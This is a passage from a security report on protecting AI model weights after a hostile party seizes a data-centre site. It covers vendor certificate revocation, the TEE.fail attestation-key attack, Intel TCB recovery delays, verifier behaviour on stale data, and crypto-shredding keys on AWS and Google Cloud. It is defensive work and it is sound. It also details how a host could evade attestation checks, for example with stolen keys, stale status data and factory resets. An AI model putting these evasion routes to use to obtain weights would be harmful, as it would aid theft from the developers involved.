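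A list of refused chips can also protect the developer's other sites after a seizure. The host may sell some of the seized GPUs, and a few years later an honest operator might install them at site B without knowing where they came from. By then, somebody may have opened or modified them. Disabling site A's key would not stop these GPUs from receiving site B's key, so the developer should keep them on the list and apply it to all its keys.

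## Vendor revocation of a chip's attestation certificate

All verifiers rely on the chip vendor's certificates, so if the vendor revokes a chip's certificate, any developer's verifier that checks for revocations should reject the chip's attestations. A developer's own list of chips protects only that developer's models. Developers cannot revoke the certificates themselves and have to ask the vendor to do it. Intel's response to an attack in 2025 is the best public example of a vendor doing this, though it involved a leaked key rather than a seized building.

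### Intel and the TEE.fail key

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on protected environments from Intel and AMD. With physical access to a server, they recovered the secret key it uses to sign attestations. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, puts the cost at about $1,000 in equipment and the time at about 15 minutes.

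The researchers used such a key to forge an Intel report that contained nonsensical software fingerprints but still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also ran GPU programs outside a protected environment while passing the attestation checks for NVIDIA's product.

A related attack called WireTap, disclosed four weeks earlier, worked on older Intel servers. According to the Ritual essay, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of a blockchain called Secret Network, which then sent them its secret seed. A key broker for model weights similarly checks an attestation before releasing the data key. A host with a leaked attestation key could therefore get the data key sent to an unprotected machine, unless the developer's policy rejected the request for some other reason.

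Intel and AMD published advisories on TEE.fail, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and did not mention revocation. But the researchers behind the attack had built a bot that signed false attestations on request with a genuine Intel key, so a known Intel key was in public use.

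Intel responded by updating its certificate revocation lists, which are signed lists of the certificates it no longer vouches for. A verifier with an updated list should reject the bot's reports. In a notice on its support forum, Intel asked everyone who runs a verifier to make sure their list dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, which was 12 days after the researchers published. Intel credits the researchers with reporting the attack, so it presumably knew about the attack before they published, but it does not say when it learned which key the bot was using.

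The researchers had bundled the bot with a sample program that checked its reports using a saved copy of Intel's list. Intel warned that the program would continue to accept the reports because nobody had updated that copy. The signatures were still mathematically valid, and a verifier can learn of a revocation only from newer data.

Intel may have revoked other keys since then. Each entry in a revocation list gives a certificate's serial number and revocation date, so a developer can find new entries by comparing successive downloads, but cannot tell from an entry alone who owned the chip or where it was.

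### One chip, one authority or the root

Vendors arrange their certificates in a chain. A root certificate authenticates intermediate authorities, which authenticate individual chips. When a vendor revokes a certificate, everything below it in the chain also stops passing attestation.

Intel has two intermediate certificate authorities, one for multi-processor platforms and one for single-processor platforms. Each publishes a revocation list for the platforms it has certified, and the root authority publishes a list for the two intermediates. The addresses in Intel's TEE.fail notice all lead to the multi-processor list. A verifier that had refreshed only the single-processor list would have kept accepting the bot's reports.

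A platform's certificate is valid for about seven years, so a leaked key that nobody reports could remain useful for a long time. Each certificate covers only one firmware level, so to block a platform completely, Intel would have to revoke the platform's certificates for every level and issue no new ones. If each of the 100 servers in the invented example had certificates for three firmware levels, Intel would need to revoke 300 certificates.

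Revoking an intermediate authority would be far more disruptive. If Intel revoked the multi-processor authority because of one seized site, the same kind of server would also fail attestation at a hospital in another country that used it to protect patient records. Intel would presumably do this only if somebody had stolen the authority's signing key. Removing trust in the root would affect every Intel platform that depends on it. Because the root signs its own certificate, verifiers would have to delete it from the roots they trust instead of waiting for a revocation list.

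AMD limits the damage somewhat by using a separate root for most product lines. Its Milan chips have one root and one intermediate authority, and its Genoa and Siena chips share another pair. Revoking Genoa's intermediate would leave Milan servers working. A different intermediate covers AMD's provider-level keys, so servers that sign with those keys would continue to pass attestation unless AMD revoked that intermediate too.

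An NVIDIA GPU presents a chain of five certificates. NVIDIA describes a similar hierarchy for its network switches, in which the lowest certificate authorities belong to particular factories. If GPUs follow the same pattern, revoking one of their lowest authorities would disable attestation for GPUs made at the same factory, including many that were never at the seized site.

| What the vendor revokes | What stops passing attestation | Unrelated customers affected |
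|---|---|---|
| One Intel platform certificate | One platform at one firmware level | Anyone else who uses that platform |
| Intel's multi-processor authority | Every platform it has certified | Customers worldwide |
| AMD's intermediate for chip keys | Every chip in the product line that signs with its own key | Customers worldwide |
| One NVIDIA GPU's own certificate | That GPU | Anyone else who uses it |
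| A root certificate | Everything below it | Customers worldwide, but only in the product lines it covers for AMD |

Even the narrowest revocation can affect another developer that runs its model on the same server, because that developer's verifier will also reject the server at the next restart. The second developer may welcome this if the host has turned hostile, but not if the vendor acted on a mistaken report.

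### AMD and the single chip

AMD publishes a revocation list for each product line, but the list is almost useless against a single chip because it identifies certificates by serial number, and every AMD chip's certificate has the serial number zero. AMD could revoke the certificate of an intermediate authority, which has a proper serial number, but that would invalidate the certificates of every chip in the product line.

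AMD does not seem to intend to revoke individual chips' certificates. Debian distributes Google's open-source verifier for AMD attestations. According to a comment in Debian's *verify.go*, Google's programmers understood from discussions with AMD that AMD was not expected ever to revoke a chip's certificate explicitly, because newer firmware versions supersede the old certificates. Accordingly, the verifier's function for checking whether a chip's certificate is revoked ignores that certificate and checks only the intermediate authority.

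A comment in Google's code is weaker evidence than a statement from AMD would be, but it fits the use of zero for every serial number. Requiring a firmware update may not shut out an attacker who has the root secret from which a Milan chip derives its signing keys, because the attacker could presumably derive the keys for newer firmware levels too. Shen and Qin (2026) report extracting this secret in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*.

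AMD might instead refuse to issue new certificates for a seized chip. It creates each certificate on request, so in principle it could reject requests that name particular chips, although its specification describes no such measure. A host that had already saved a certificate could still present it until it expired, seven years after issue. A host could also stockpile certificates for upcoming firmware, because AMD lets customers download them before the firmware is released. For an AMD chip, the developer's own list is therefore more dependable than anything AMD currently documents.

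### NVIDIA's online status service

NVIDIA runs a service that reports the status of a GPU's certificates. A verifier sends a certificate's serial number and details of its issuer, and the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The example in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows an answer issued on 11 September 2024, with the next update due 24 hours later. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate a minute after issuing that answer, a verifier that had saved the answer could keep accepting the GPU for almost another day.

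A verifier can avoid saved answers by including a nonce in each query, if the service returns the nonce. NVIDIA makes the nonce optional, and its example command leaves it out. In the newest version of its attestation claims, NVIDIA reports separately whether the nonce matched, whether the answer's signature was valid, and why NVIDIA revoked the certificate. A developer's key-release policy can require a matching nonce before it accepts an answer of "good".

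NVIDIA also offers to verify attestation itself through its Remote Attestation Service. The service returns an error and no usable claims if a certificate is revoked or unknown, or if the service cannot reach the status service. A key broker that requires a successful result would then refuse the request. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises a user whose GPU chain contains a revoked certificate to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. This is reasonable advice for an honest customer with a compromised GPU, but a hostile host has no reason to follow it.

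NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, the only kind of revocation that the issuer can later lift under the certificate standard NVIDIA uses. A hold would suit the first days of a seizure, when it may be unclear whether the site is lost or merely cut off. NVIDIA's attestation claims include a warning field, which it fills in when a certificate is revoked with the reason "CERT_HOLD". Its documentation does not specify whether a hold alone makes the overall attestation result fail, so a developer should write its own policy to refuse any GPU whose claims carry the warning.

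For isolated sites that cannot contact NVIDIA for every check, NVIDIA offers Trust Outpost, an on-premises system that stores certificate status responses and firmware reference values. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes it as suitable for air-gapped systems and strict data-sovereignty rules, and customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it. After a seizure, the host would control this system. The host could not forge NVIDIA's signature on a response, but it could block new responses and keep using old ones until they expired. A developer avoids this problem if its verifier is in its own country and queries NVIDIA directly.

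### When the verifier has old data

How quickly a revocation works therefore depends on how each verifier treats old or missing data. Google's verifier for AMD chips reuses its saved revocation list until the date AMD has given for the next one. If it then cannot download a new list, it returns a special error that lets the calling program continue anyway, an approach known as failing open. The argument for failing open is that a network fault at AMD would otherwise stop customers everywhere from starting their servers.

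According to *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* by Anjuna, which makes software for protected environments, the company's verifier refuses every AMD attestation if it has no current revocation list. By default, it stops accepting a list after 24 hours, even if AMD's expiry date is later. Staff at an isolated site download the list on a connected machine and carry it to the verifier. The verifier rejects a list that lacks AMD's signature, has expired, or is older than the one it already holds, so a host cannot undo a revocation by loading an earlier list.

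Staff at an isolated site who find it tiresome to bring in a new list every day can turn off Anjuna's 24-hour limit and rely only on AMD's expiry date. This reduces the work, but a revoked certificate can stay in use longer. In an emergency, an operator can also suspend revocation checks for up to a week. According to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*, the verifier cannot detect revoked certificates during that time, though it logs a warning at every attestation.

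The emergency override is helpful when AMD's service is down, but a host that has taken over the operator's account could use it to suspend the checks just as the vendor publishes a revocation. The developer should therefore keep both that account and the verifier out of the facility. For frontier weights, it should also choose a verifier that refuses requests when it has no recent data. Some servers will then be unable to restart during a vendor outage, but this seems an acceptable tradeoff for not releasing keys to hardware that the vendor no longer trusts.

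### Asking a vendor to act

A developer can send a revocation request to each vendor. In its TEE.fail notice, Intel tells anyone who suspects malicious use of a genuine attestation key to contact its Product Security Incident Response Team. NVIDIA has a similar team, but *Report Vulnerability* directs companies that build NVIDIA's chips into their own products to their customer program manager. NVIDIA also lists a "Report Compromise" page on its device certificate site, which looks like the most direct route for a GPU key. AMD accepts reports of security flaws from outside researchers, but its certificate specification gives no procedure for requesting a revocation.

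These routes are mainly for people who have found a technical fault. Intel asks for the affected product and version, a description of the vulnerability and any known exploits. A developer that has lost control of a site may have none of this. It has evidence that somebody else now controls the building, and a list of chips that were working correctly when it last checked them.

We found no public policy in which Intel, AMD or NVIDIA says it will revoke a chip because somebody seized the facility. NVIDIA's device-identity site has a section for certificate policies, so a developer should ask NVIDIA whether those policies cover a change of control. A developer should not assume that a vendor will agree to revoke a chip or decide within a particular time.

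Vendors would have good reasons to agree to revoke a certificate. Intel's protected environments are not meant to withstand physical attacks such as TEE.fail. AMD takes the same position in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, where it says it plans no mitigation for another physical attack. If the technology depends on keeping attackers away from the hardware, an attestation from a building under hostile control is much less trustworthy than it appears. The vendor may also be the only party that can warn every other developer's verifier.

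A vendor might refuse to revoke the certificates of seized chips on the grounds that physical security is the customer's responsibility. The chips are not faulty, and their legal owner may be the operator or the new host. Foreign governments would probably hesitate to buy chips if the vendor might revoke their certificates during a political dispute. The vendor would also have to decide whose account of the seizure to believe, and could be sued if it chose wrongly. The decision is much simpler when a key has leaked, because a forged attestation report is direct evidence that the vendor can no longer rely on the signature.

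Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement would let an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular platform, separate from the proof that the chip is genuine. A verifier could then require both a genuine chip and a current endorsement. According to the Ritual essay, the scheme is optional and Intel has not yet shipped the tools for it. An operator with its head office outside the host's country could withdraw the endorsements for a seized site without waiting for Intel to revoke the chips' certificates. The endorsements would give no protection if the host also captured the key that signs them.

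Until something like this is available, the developer's best opportunity is before it delivers the weights, when it could ask the vendor to agree in writing on what evidence of a seizure would be enough, who may present it, and whether the vendor would begin with a hold. A company that buys GPUs in very large numbers might get such terms, but a smaller developer that rents servers probably would not, and it may have no contract with the vendor at all.

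### After a revocation at the 100-server site

Suppose the developer reports the seizure on the first day, and the vendors revoke the site's certificates 12 days later, as quickly as Intel acted after TEE.fail. The 80 running copies keep working. If the developer has done nothing else, the host will have started the 20 idle servers long before the revocation, bringing the total to 100 running copies.

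From then on, any server that restarts will fail attestation if the verifier has fresh data. If two servers a day need restarting, the host will lose twenty copies over ten days and be back to 80. But if the developer disabled the site's data key on the first day, the vendor's action adds little protection for the developer's weights at this site.

Vendor revocation is more useful to other developers, who may not know that the site has changed hands and whose verifiers would otherwise release keys to its chips as usual. It also protects against a host that has taken a signing key from one of the seized servers and is sending forged attestations to several companies' brokers. The developer may not be able to tell which of the 100 servers the host has opened, so it would have to ask the vendor to revoke the certificates for all of them.

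The host might try to get around a revocation by giving a server a new identity. The Ritual essay says that a factory reset of an Intel platform regenerates one of its identifiers, the Platform Instance ID, and invalidates old endorsements. An honest owner can use this reset to recover after a leak, but a hostile host could use it and then try to register the server with Intel as a new platform. Intel's certificate specification does not cover whether Intel would refuse. A developer that accepts only the platforms on its own list would still reject the server under its new identity.

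Revocation also leaves the chips working. The host can use a revoked GPU for anything that does not require attestation, such as running an extracted copy of the weights or an openly published model.

A key that leaks unnoticed is harder to deal with. The TEE.fail researchers announced their attack and ran a public bot, which made their key easy to identify. A thief would keep the theft secret and use the key sparingly. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a question on Intel's support forum, Elod points out that somebody could extract a key months or years before a customer installs the processor, for example if the CPU is second-hand. Elod asked Intel how a customer could recover, how long that would take, and when verifiers would begin to reject the stolen key. The thread shows no reply.

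The developer can look for signs of such a key in its log of key releases. The log might show a platform that normally restarts once a month requesting a key twice in a day, or a platform requesting one while its running copy is still answering prompts. Either would justify an investigation, but a thief could wait for a genuine restart and send a single forged request at about the same time. Unless somebody notices the stolen key and reports it to the vendor, its certificate remains valid, and even a verifier with today's revocation list will accept the forged attestation.

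## Vendor withdrawal of trust in outdated firmware

A vendor can also withdraw trust from every chip that runs a flawed version of its firmware. Intel calls this a TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base, which is the hardware, firmware and software that the protection depends on. Intel started five TCB recoveries between February 2024 and February 2026, so the procedure is far more routine than revoking a single chip's certificate.

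A TCB recovery encourages operators to install security fixes, though a hostile host can install them too. Developers have good reason to insist on the fixes, because a host that controls a server's ordinary software may be able to use a firmware flaw to break into the protected environment.

### How a TCB recovery works

Each part of the trusted computing base has a security version number, which Intel can raise when it fixes a flaw. The process in Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* runs roughly like this:

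1. Intel fixes a flaw in, for example, the processor's microcode (its lowest-level instructions) and releases an update with a higher version number.
2. At or shortly after public disclosure of the flaw, Intel publishes new signed status data, which gives the status of each combination of version numbers for each type of processor.
3. The operator installs the update and, in some cases, gets a new certificate for the server.
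4. When the server next requests a key, its attestation includes the version numbers of what it is running.
5. The verifier looks up those numbers in the status data and labels the server "UpToDate", "OutOfDate" or one of several statuses in between.

The developer's key-release policy determines whether a server labeled "OutOfDate" is refused the key. Intel's *Platform TCB* says that customers may need to accept an out-of-date server, within limits, to keep their business running. It suggests checking the server's status, the date of its firmware level and the security advisories that apply to it. A policy that accepts only "UpToDate" can be too strict, because a fully patched server may get a different label, for example if a hardware setting still needs changing.

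One of Intel's sample policies accepts an out-of-date server until seven months after Intel published the server's old firmware level, so the time left after a new disclosure varies. A server that met recovery 19, published on 13 May 2025, could have skipped recovery 20 in August and kept receiving keys until 13 December, four months after the disclosure. A server that met recovery 20 but skipped recovery 21 would have had one month. A developer can set a fixed grace period by counting from the new disclosure instead.

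### Recovery 21 and the 12-month delay

Intel started recovery 21 on 10 February 2026. It applies only to Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's technology for protected virtual machines. The fix is a new version of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates those machines from the rest of the server. Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors need version 1.5.24, and most Xeon 6 models need 2.0.14.

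Intel (2026) rated one of the two advisories behind the recovery high severity. The flaws it covers include a race condition (an error that depends on the timing of events) that could give extra privileges to an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines. At a seized site, the host controls the hypervisor.

Intel made the new status data available on the day of disclosure, but only to verifiers that request "early" data or request recovery 21 by number. Other verifiers receive the default "standard" data, which Intel updates 12 months later. For recovery 21, that update is on 10 February 2027.

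Suppose that on 4 December 2026, 297 days after disclosure, a server has every fix up to recovery 20 but not the new TDX module. Its label depends on which data the verifier requests:

| Data requested | Recovery it reflects on 4 December 2026 | Label for the server |
|---|---|---|
| Default ("standard") | 20 | Up to date |
| Number 21 | 21 | Out of date |
| "Early" | 21, or a later one if Intel has started it | Out of date |

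Default data will not identify this server as out of date for another 68 days. Until then, a developer using that data could refuse every server it identifies as out of date and still release a key to this one, because the verifier would report no problem.

Saved data can extend the delay. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* forbids production systems from downloading status data for every check, so they have to save copies. These currently expire 30 days after download. A verifier that downloaded the default data on 9 February 2027 could keep using it until 11 March, 394 days after disclosure. A developer should refresh its saved data as soon as Intel announces a recovery.

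Developers that use Intel's verification service, Intel Trust Authority, avoid the 12-month wait. According to Intel, the service applies each recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. The developer still has to write a policy that acts on the result.

Even early data can lag behind the latest known flaws. On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed a flaw in some Xeon 6 processors and said it planned another TCB recovery, but gave no number or date, and no announcement of either has turned up since. On the same day, Intel (2026) disclosed flaws in TDX module versions up to 1.5.28 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and up to 2.0.16 on Xeon 6. Those ranges include the versions recovery 21 requires, so a server can satisfy recovery 21 and still have a flaw Intel rates as high severity. Until Intel publishes newer status data, the developer has to ask the operator for the newer module and cannot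 treat "UpToDate" as proof that the server has it.

### When the host supplies the status data

A host may be able to exploit the delay even if the developer wants the newest data. Under Intel's setup instructions, the infrastructure provider runs a service that saves status data for its servers. If the developer's verifier relies on that service, a hostile host can supply an older file with a genuine Intel signature.

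*Act now* (Beekman, 2025) criticises Intel for letting hosts delay security updates without customers knowing. Intel kept several versions of its status data valid at once, and a verifier that relied only on Intel's root certificate could not tell whether it had the newest. This was a minor problem when the versions were at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to as much as six months for the recovery of March 2024 and 12 months for that of November 2024, so a host could delay an update for up to a year. Beekman works at Fortanix, which sells security software for protected environments and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the criticism is specific and easy to check.

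In older guidance, Intel explained that platform owners could get the longest possible grace period by downloading the old status data the day before the new data came out, then installing the updates as time allowed. This is reasonable for an honest operator with thousands of servers to update, but a hostile host could do the same.

Fortanix reported the problem to Intel in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of evaluation data numbers. Each recovery raises the number in the status data by one, so a verifier can compare it with Intel's list and reject data that is too old. The developer has to configure this check and should download the list directly from Intel, because a host that can supply old status data might also supply an old list.

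Requesting data by number also helps when recoveries overlap. The Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, gives the example of a second recovery that begins less than 12 months after the first. Early data then reflects the second recovery, while default data still reflects the one before the first. A customer whose servers have only the first set of fixes can request the first recovery's data by number.

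Intel allows a transition mainly to avoid cutting off customers. It warns that if every unpatched server became out of date at once, a service that relies on attestation could lose a large share of its users. Cloud companies need time to update all their servers, and customers may have to change their own software too.

Intel's early data can also be wrong. Scott_R_Intel reported in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that, under the early data for recovery 19, some platforms needed a new BIOS (the firmware that starts a server) to get the best status, when a simpler microcode update should have been enough. A developer that refused every server below the best status would have turned away properly patched ones.

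These are good reasons for a transition, but 12 months seems far too long for frontier weights on a few hundred servers. Operators can move much faster. Flashbots, which runs blockchain software in protected environments, said in its *TDX Security Update 2026.08.11* (2026) that it had patched its affected systems against two TDX flaws before Intel disclosed them, although it still had some other hosts to patch. A developer could use Intel's early data, allow perhaps two weeks for installation, and approve exceptions individually if the data turns out to be wrong.

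### AMD's versioned keys and NVIDIA's signed measurements

AMD's chips use a different signing key for each firmware level. The key's certificate contains the version numbers of the chip's security firmware and microcode, so the verifier can read them. A host therefore cannot claim a fix it has not installed, unless it has extracted the chip's root secret, as Shen and Qin report doing.

An older AMD certificate stays valid after AMD fixes a flaw, so a verifier with no minimum firmware version would accept an attestation from firmware with a known flaw until the certificate expired. The developer therefore has to set a minimum version in its own policy, follow AMD's security notices, and raise the minimum when AMD publishes a security fix. It can do this without waiting for AMD to change any status data.

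NVIDIA publishes signed reference measurements, the fingerprints that a verifier expects, for each release of its GPU drivers and firmware. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows how anyone can list the available releases and download their measurements.

NVIDIA can withdraw trust from a release by revoking the certificate that signed its reference measurements. The fingerprints would still match, but a verifier that checks the certificate's status should reject them. The IETF page examines one such certificate for ConnectX-7, a network card. That certificate is valid until the end of 2039 and lists addresses where a verifier can check whether NVIDIA has revoked it. The certificate seems to cover the card's firmware in general, so revoking it might also make a verifier reject releases that have no flaw.

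NVIDIA may be able to act more precisely on GPUs. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* has a column for the status of the reference measurements for each supported combination of GPU firmware and driver. The matrix also refers to a "CERTHOLD" status, which suggests that NVIDIA can put a release on hold, just as it can put a GPU's certificate on hold. NVIDIA's download service sets no time limit for keeping a file, so a verifier with saved measurements could keep accepting a withdrawn release if it never checked the certificate again.

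### Which servers lose trust, and how they regain it

Intel's status data applies to a type of processor at a particular firmware level, wherever the server is. Recovery 21 applies to every fourth-generation Xeon server that runs TDX without the new module, whether a hostile government or an honest cloud company owns it, but not to third-generation Xeon servers. A customer is affected only if its verifier uses the new data and its policy refuses out-of-date servers.

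A developer cannot use a TCB recovery against one seized site. Even if Intel wanted to help, it would have to declare a firmware version out of date for customers worldwide, and the host could respond by installing the next version.

Installing the update is often easy. Intel publishes microcode on a public website, so a hostile host can download it. A new BIOS normally comes from the server's manufacturer, which might refuse to deal with the host but would find it hard to withhold an update it has already posted publicly. After the host patches a server, Intel's certificate service returns the certificate for the server's new patch level, and no step in this process checks who controls the building.

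According to Intel, an operator must register a server with Intel again after a recovery that affects platform firmware other than the TDX module. Intel might then be able to refuse a seized server, though its instructions do not mention such a check. Recovery 21 changed only the TDX module, so it does not require a new registration.

Suppose the host takes over the hypothetical 100-server site without the developer noticing, and Intel starts a recovery a week later. The developer uses early data and refuses all out-of-date servers, so the twenty idle servers cannot load the model. The host then installs the new firmware on them and restarts them. They now pass attestation, and the host has 100 running copies. The recovery delays the host only for as long as the update takes, which could be less than a day.

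The host might patch a server to get the key and then try to restore the flawed version. It would have trouble downgrading while the model was running, at least with microcode, because Intel's processors do not load a version with a lower security version number than the current one. NVIDIA does not support downgrading its HGX Hopper server firmware from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the host restarted the server to get around these limits, it would lose the running copy and have to pass attestation again with the old firmware.

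Once a processor reaches the end of its servicing life, Intel stops checking it for flaws and releasing updates, and it no longer gets a positive result in the newest status data. A host that held the site for long enough would therefore be unable to pass a strict verifier's checks with its original processors. By then the model might have little value, and the host could have moved the GPUs into newer servers.

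### Updates that stop running copies

A new recovery stops a running copy only if the host installs an update that requires a restart. Intel puts its updates into categories, which differ in whether a protected virtual machine can keep running:

| Update | Intel's category | Can a running copy continue? |
|---|---|---|
| New TDX module | TDX_M | Yes, if the hypervisor supports updates that preserve protected machines; otherwise the server must restart |
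| Microcode loaded by the operating system, for TDX | MCU_OSPL_TDX_TCBR | Yes, under the same condition |
| Microcode delivered in a new BIOS | MCU_BIOS_TCBR | No, because the server has to restart to load it |
| New startup security code in the BIOS | ACM_BIOS | No, the server needs a cold reset, which includes switching off the power |
| Update to Intel's Trusted Execution Technology | ACM_SINIT | No, the update ends all virtual machines |

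Recovery 21 falls into the first row, so an honest operator with a suitable hypervisor can install it without interrupting service. Recovery 20 was more disruptive because, on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons, it included microcode that had to come in a new BIOS, which required restarting each server. If the developer had disabled the key, the host of a seized site would lose a running copy with each restart. But the host can decline the update and leave the 80 running servers as they are.

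The developer cannot force the host to patch its servers, and leaving them unpatched could even help the host. If Intel discloses a flaw after the seizure, the host learns that its 80 running servers have a weakness that might let it read protected memory. Advisories usually leave out the details of an attack, but the host has the servers and can compare the old and new firmware to find what Intel changed. If it then manages to read the memory, it will have an extracted copy of the weights.

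A developer can reduce this risk before a seizure by requiring prompt updates, so that the host starts with no publicly known flaws. It can also require running copies to renew their authorisation, as OPAQUE's manifest does, and to provide a fresh attestation each time. With daily renewal and no grace period, an unpatched server would have to stop within about a day of the verifier receiving new status data. The host could avoid this by installing the update without a restart, but that would also close the flaw it hoped to use.

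## Destroying the keys to stored weights

Every action described so far leaves the wrapping key intact. Even if the developer refuses to use it, anyone who obtained it later could unlock the files the host has kept. The developer can remove this risk by destroying the key, a method known as cryptographic erasure or crypto-shredding.

After a seizure, the developer cannot reach every copy of a file to delete it, but cryptographic erasure requires access only to the keys. Once every copy of the key is gone, the original files are unreadable, and so are the host's duplicates of them, including any the developer doesn't know about. The host could not feasibly guess a 256-bit key, since even at a billion billion tries a second it would need about 10<sup>51</sup> years on average.

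### NIST's conditions at a seized site

SP 800-88, the standard US guidance on wiping storage media, comes from NIST, the government's standards institute. The current revision, published in September 2025, is mainly for organisations that want to reuse or dispose of their own drives. The July draft of that revision, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), sets out conditions for cryptographic erasure. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, gives similar conditions in its summary of the final version, along with a minimum encryption strength of 128 bits and a requirement to keep detailed records.

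| Condition | At a facility the developer no longer controls |
|---|---|
| All the data was encrypted before it reached the disk | Met if the developer encrypted the weights before delivery and no program has since written them to disk in readable form |
| The encryption is strong enough | Met, since the developer chose the method |
| The owner knows where the keys are stored and can wipe them | Met for keys in the developer's own system, but not for keys on the host's servers |
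| The owner wipes every copy of the data key | The developer cannot confirm this |
| The owner can wipe the wrapping keys | Met if the developer also controls their backups |
| The owner can run the device's erase command | Not met, because the host has the device |
| The owner records what it erased | Possible only for the developer's own systems |

The missing erase command matters little because it is meant for drives that store their own keys, and here the wrapping key is in another country. Chandramouli and Hibbard say cryptographic erasure may be the only workable method for cloud storage, because the owner of the data has no direct access to the physical drives. A developer whose drives have been seized is in much the same position.

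The draft treats keys kept outside the storage device as a danger because someone might use a forgotten backup to recover the data. For a developer facing a seizure, however, keeping the key elsewhere makes erasure possible. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), which announces the final version, says that the revision clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable. The warning about backups still applies, but to the developer's own key-management system.

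The condition that every copy of the data key be destroyed is the most likely to fail. NIST defines a key as destroyed when no information about its value can be recovered. The developer can meet that definition for a key in its own hardware, but it cannot check for copies on a server that the host controls.

### Where a data key can survive

The host stores the weights encrypted with a data key, and the data key encrypted with a wrapping key. Destroying the wrapping key makes the encrypted data key useless, but an unencrypted copy of the data key anywhere else could still be used to decrypt the weights.

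A running server may still have a readable data key in its memory. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a similar case with its encrypted virtual disks. According to *How Amazon EBS encryption works*, the readable data key stays in memory for as long as the disk is attached to a server. *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* adds that making the wrapping key unusable affects the server and its disk only when the server next needs that key.

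The serving software should therefore wipe D as soon as it has decrypted the weights. The weights themselves remain in memory, but the key is much easier to steal because it is so much smaller. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, while the checkpoint in the invented example is one terabyte. If the host found a leak that revealed one kilobyte of protected memory a second, it could read the key in a fraction of a second and then use it to decrypt the files on its disks. Reading the weights through the same leak would take about 32 years.

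The site may also hold a sealed copy of D. To seal a key, a server encrypts it so that only the same chip running approved software can recover it. The sealed copy lets the server restart during a network outage, but also after the developer has destroyed K. A developer that wants to rely on erasure should therefore approve only software that does not seal D.

Backups of the key-management system are easier to overlook. AWS's CloudHSM service keeps a customer's keys in a dedicated cluster of tamper-resistant hardware. When the customer deletes a key, AWS tries to remove it from the cluster but not from the cluster's backups. Anyone who builds a new cluster from an old backup might recover the key. To prevent this, the customer has to find out when it created the key and delete every backup that could contain the key.

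AWS and Google Cloud can also use a key held in an outside system. Deleting the AWS entry for that key does not affect the key itself. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* describes the same limitation for outside keys that the customer manages manually, and recommends destroying the Google entry before the outside key. The developer should check who runs the outside system, because the operator may be a company in the host's country.

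The last place to check for the data key, D, is the developer's other sites. If those sites share the key, it is still in daily use there, even if the developer has thoroughly cleaned up its own systems.

### Deletion delays at AWS and Google Cloud

Destroying a key could take a fraction of a second, but AWS and Google Cloud enforce a waiting period during which the customer can cancel the deletion. Without it, most customers who deleted a key by mistake would lose their data for good.

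| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible stop | Disable the key | Disable the key version |
| Use of the key during the waiting period | Refused | Refused |
| Default wait before deletion | 30 days | 30 days |
| Permitted range | 7 to 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days, or from zero for import-only keys |
| When the customer sets the wait | When it schedules deletion | When it creates the key |
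| After the wait | AWS deletes the key and its metadata | Key material can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 more days |

Neither service will use a key that is awaiting deletion, so the host gains nothing from the broker during the waiting period. AWS tells customers in its console that the key becomes unusable immediately, but says elsewhere that such changes may take a moment to reach all its systems. The danger is that a coerced employee or a thief with an administrator's account will cancel the deletion.

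The AWS wait can last up to 24 hours longer than the customer chose, so even the minimum seven-day wait may take eight days. If a key has replicas in several AWS regions, the customer has to delete those first, and the wait for the primary key begins only when the last replica is gone. Each stage takes at least seven days, so the whole process takes at least 14. The developer should also disable each replica on the first day, especially any in the host's country.

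Google Cloud can be faster, but only if the developer chose a short waiting period when creating the key. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, the customer cannot change the period afterward. With the default, the developer would wait 30 days after a seizure, and the last traces of the key might not leave Google's backups until day 75. With the 24-hour minimum, they might not leave until day 46. Google says that the customer cannot recover the key during those last 45 days, but this does not rule out recovery by someone else.

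A developer can avoid the wait on Google Cloud by generating a key itself and importing it as an import-only key with a waiting period of zero. It then also has to destroy its original copy of the key, because importing that copy again would restore the key. Alternatively, the developer can run its own key-management hardware and wipe the key at any time. This is the fastest way to destroy a key, but it offers the least protection against an employee wiping the wrong one.

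Disabling the key before destroying it is sensible in either case. Google Cloud recommends doing this and then watching the logs for programs that still need the key. AWS keeps no record of how much data a customer has encrypted under a key, so the developer needs its own inventory of that data. The most important entry is the developer's master copy of the weights, which must be encrypted under a different key from the host's copy. Otherwise, destroying the host's key could also end the developer's own access to the model.

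### One data key for three sites

Suppose the seized facility in the invented example is site A, and the developer also runs the model at sites B and C, each with 100 servers, all in use. All three sites have the same encrypted files, under one data key D and one wrapping key K.

If the developer destroys K, neither the host nor sites B and C can unlock their stored copies through the broker. The 200 servers at B and C continue to run, but any that restart can't load the weights again. To prevent this, the developer has to encrypt the weights under a new data key and send the one-terabyte copy to each of the two sites before destroying K. Each delivery takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

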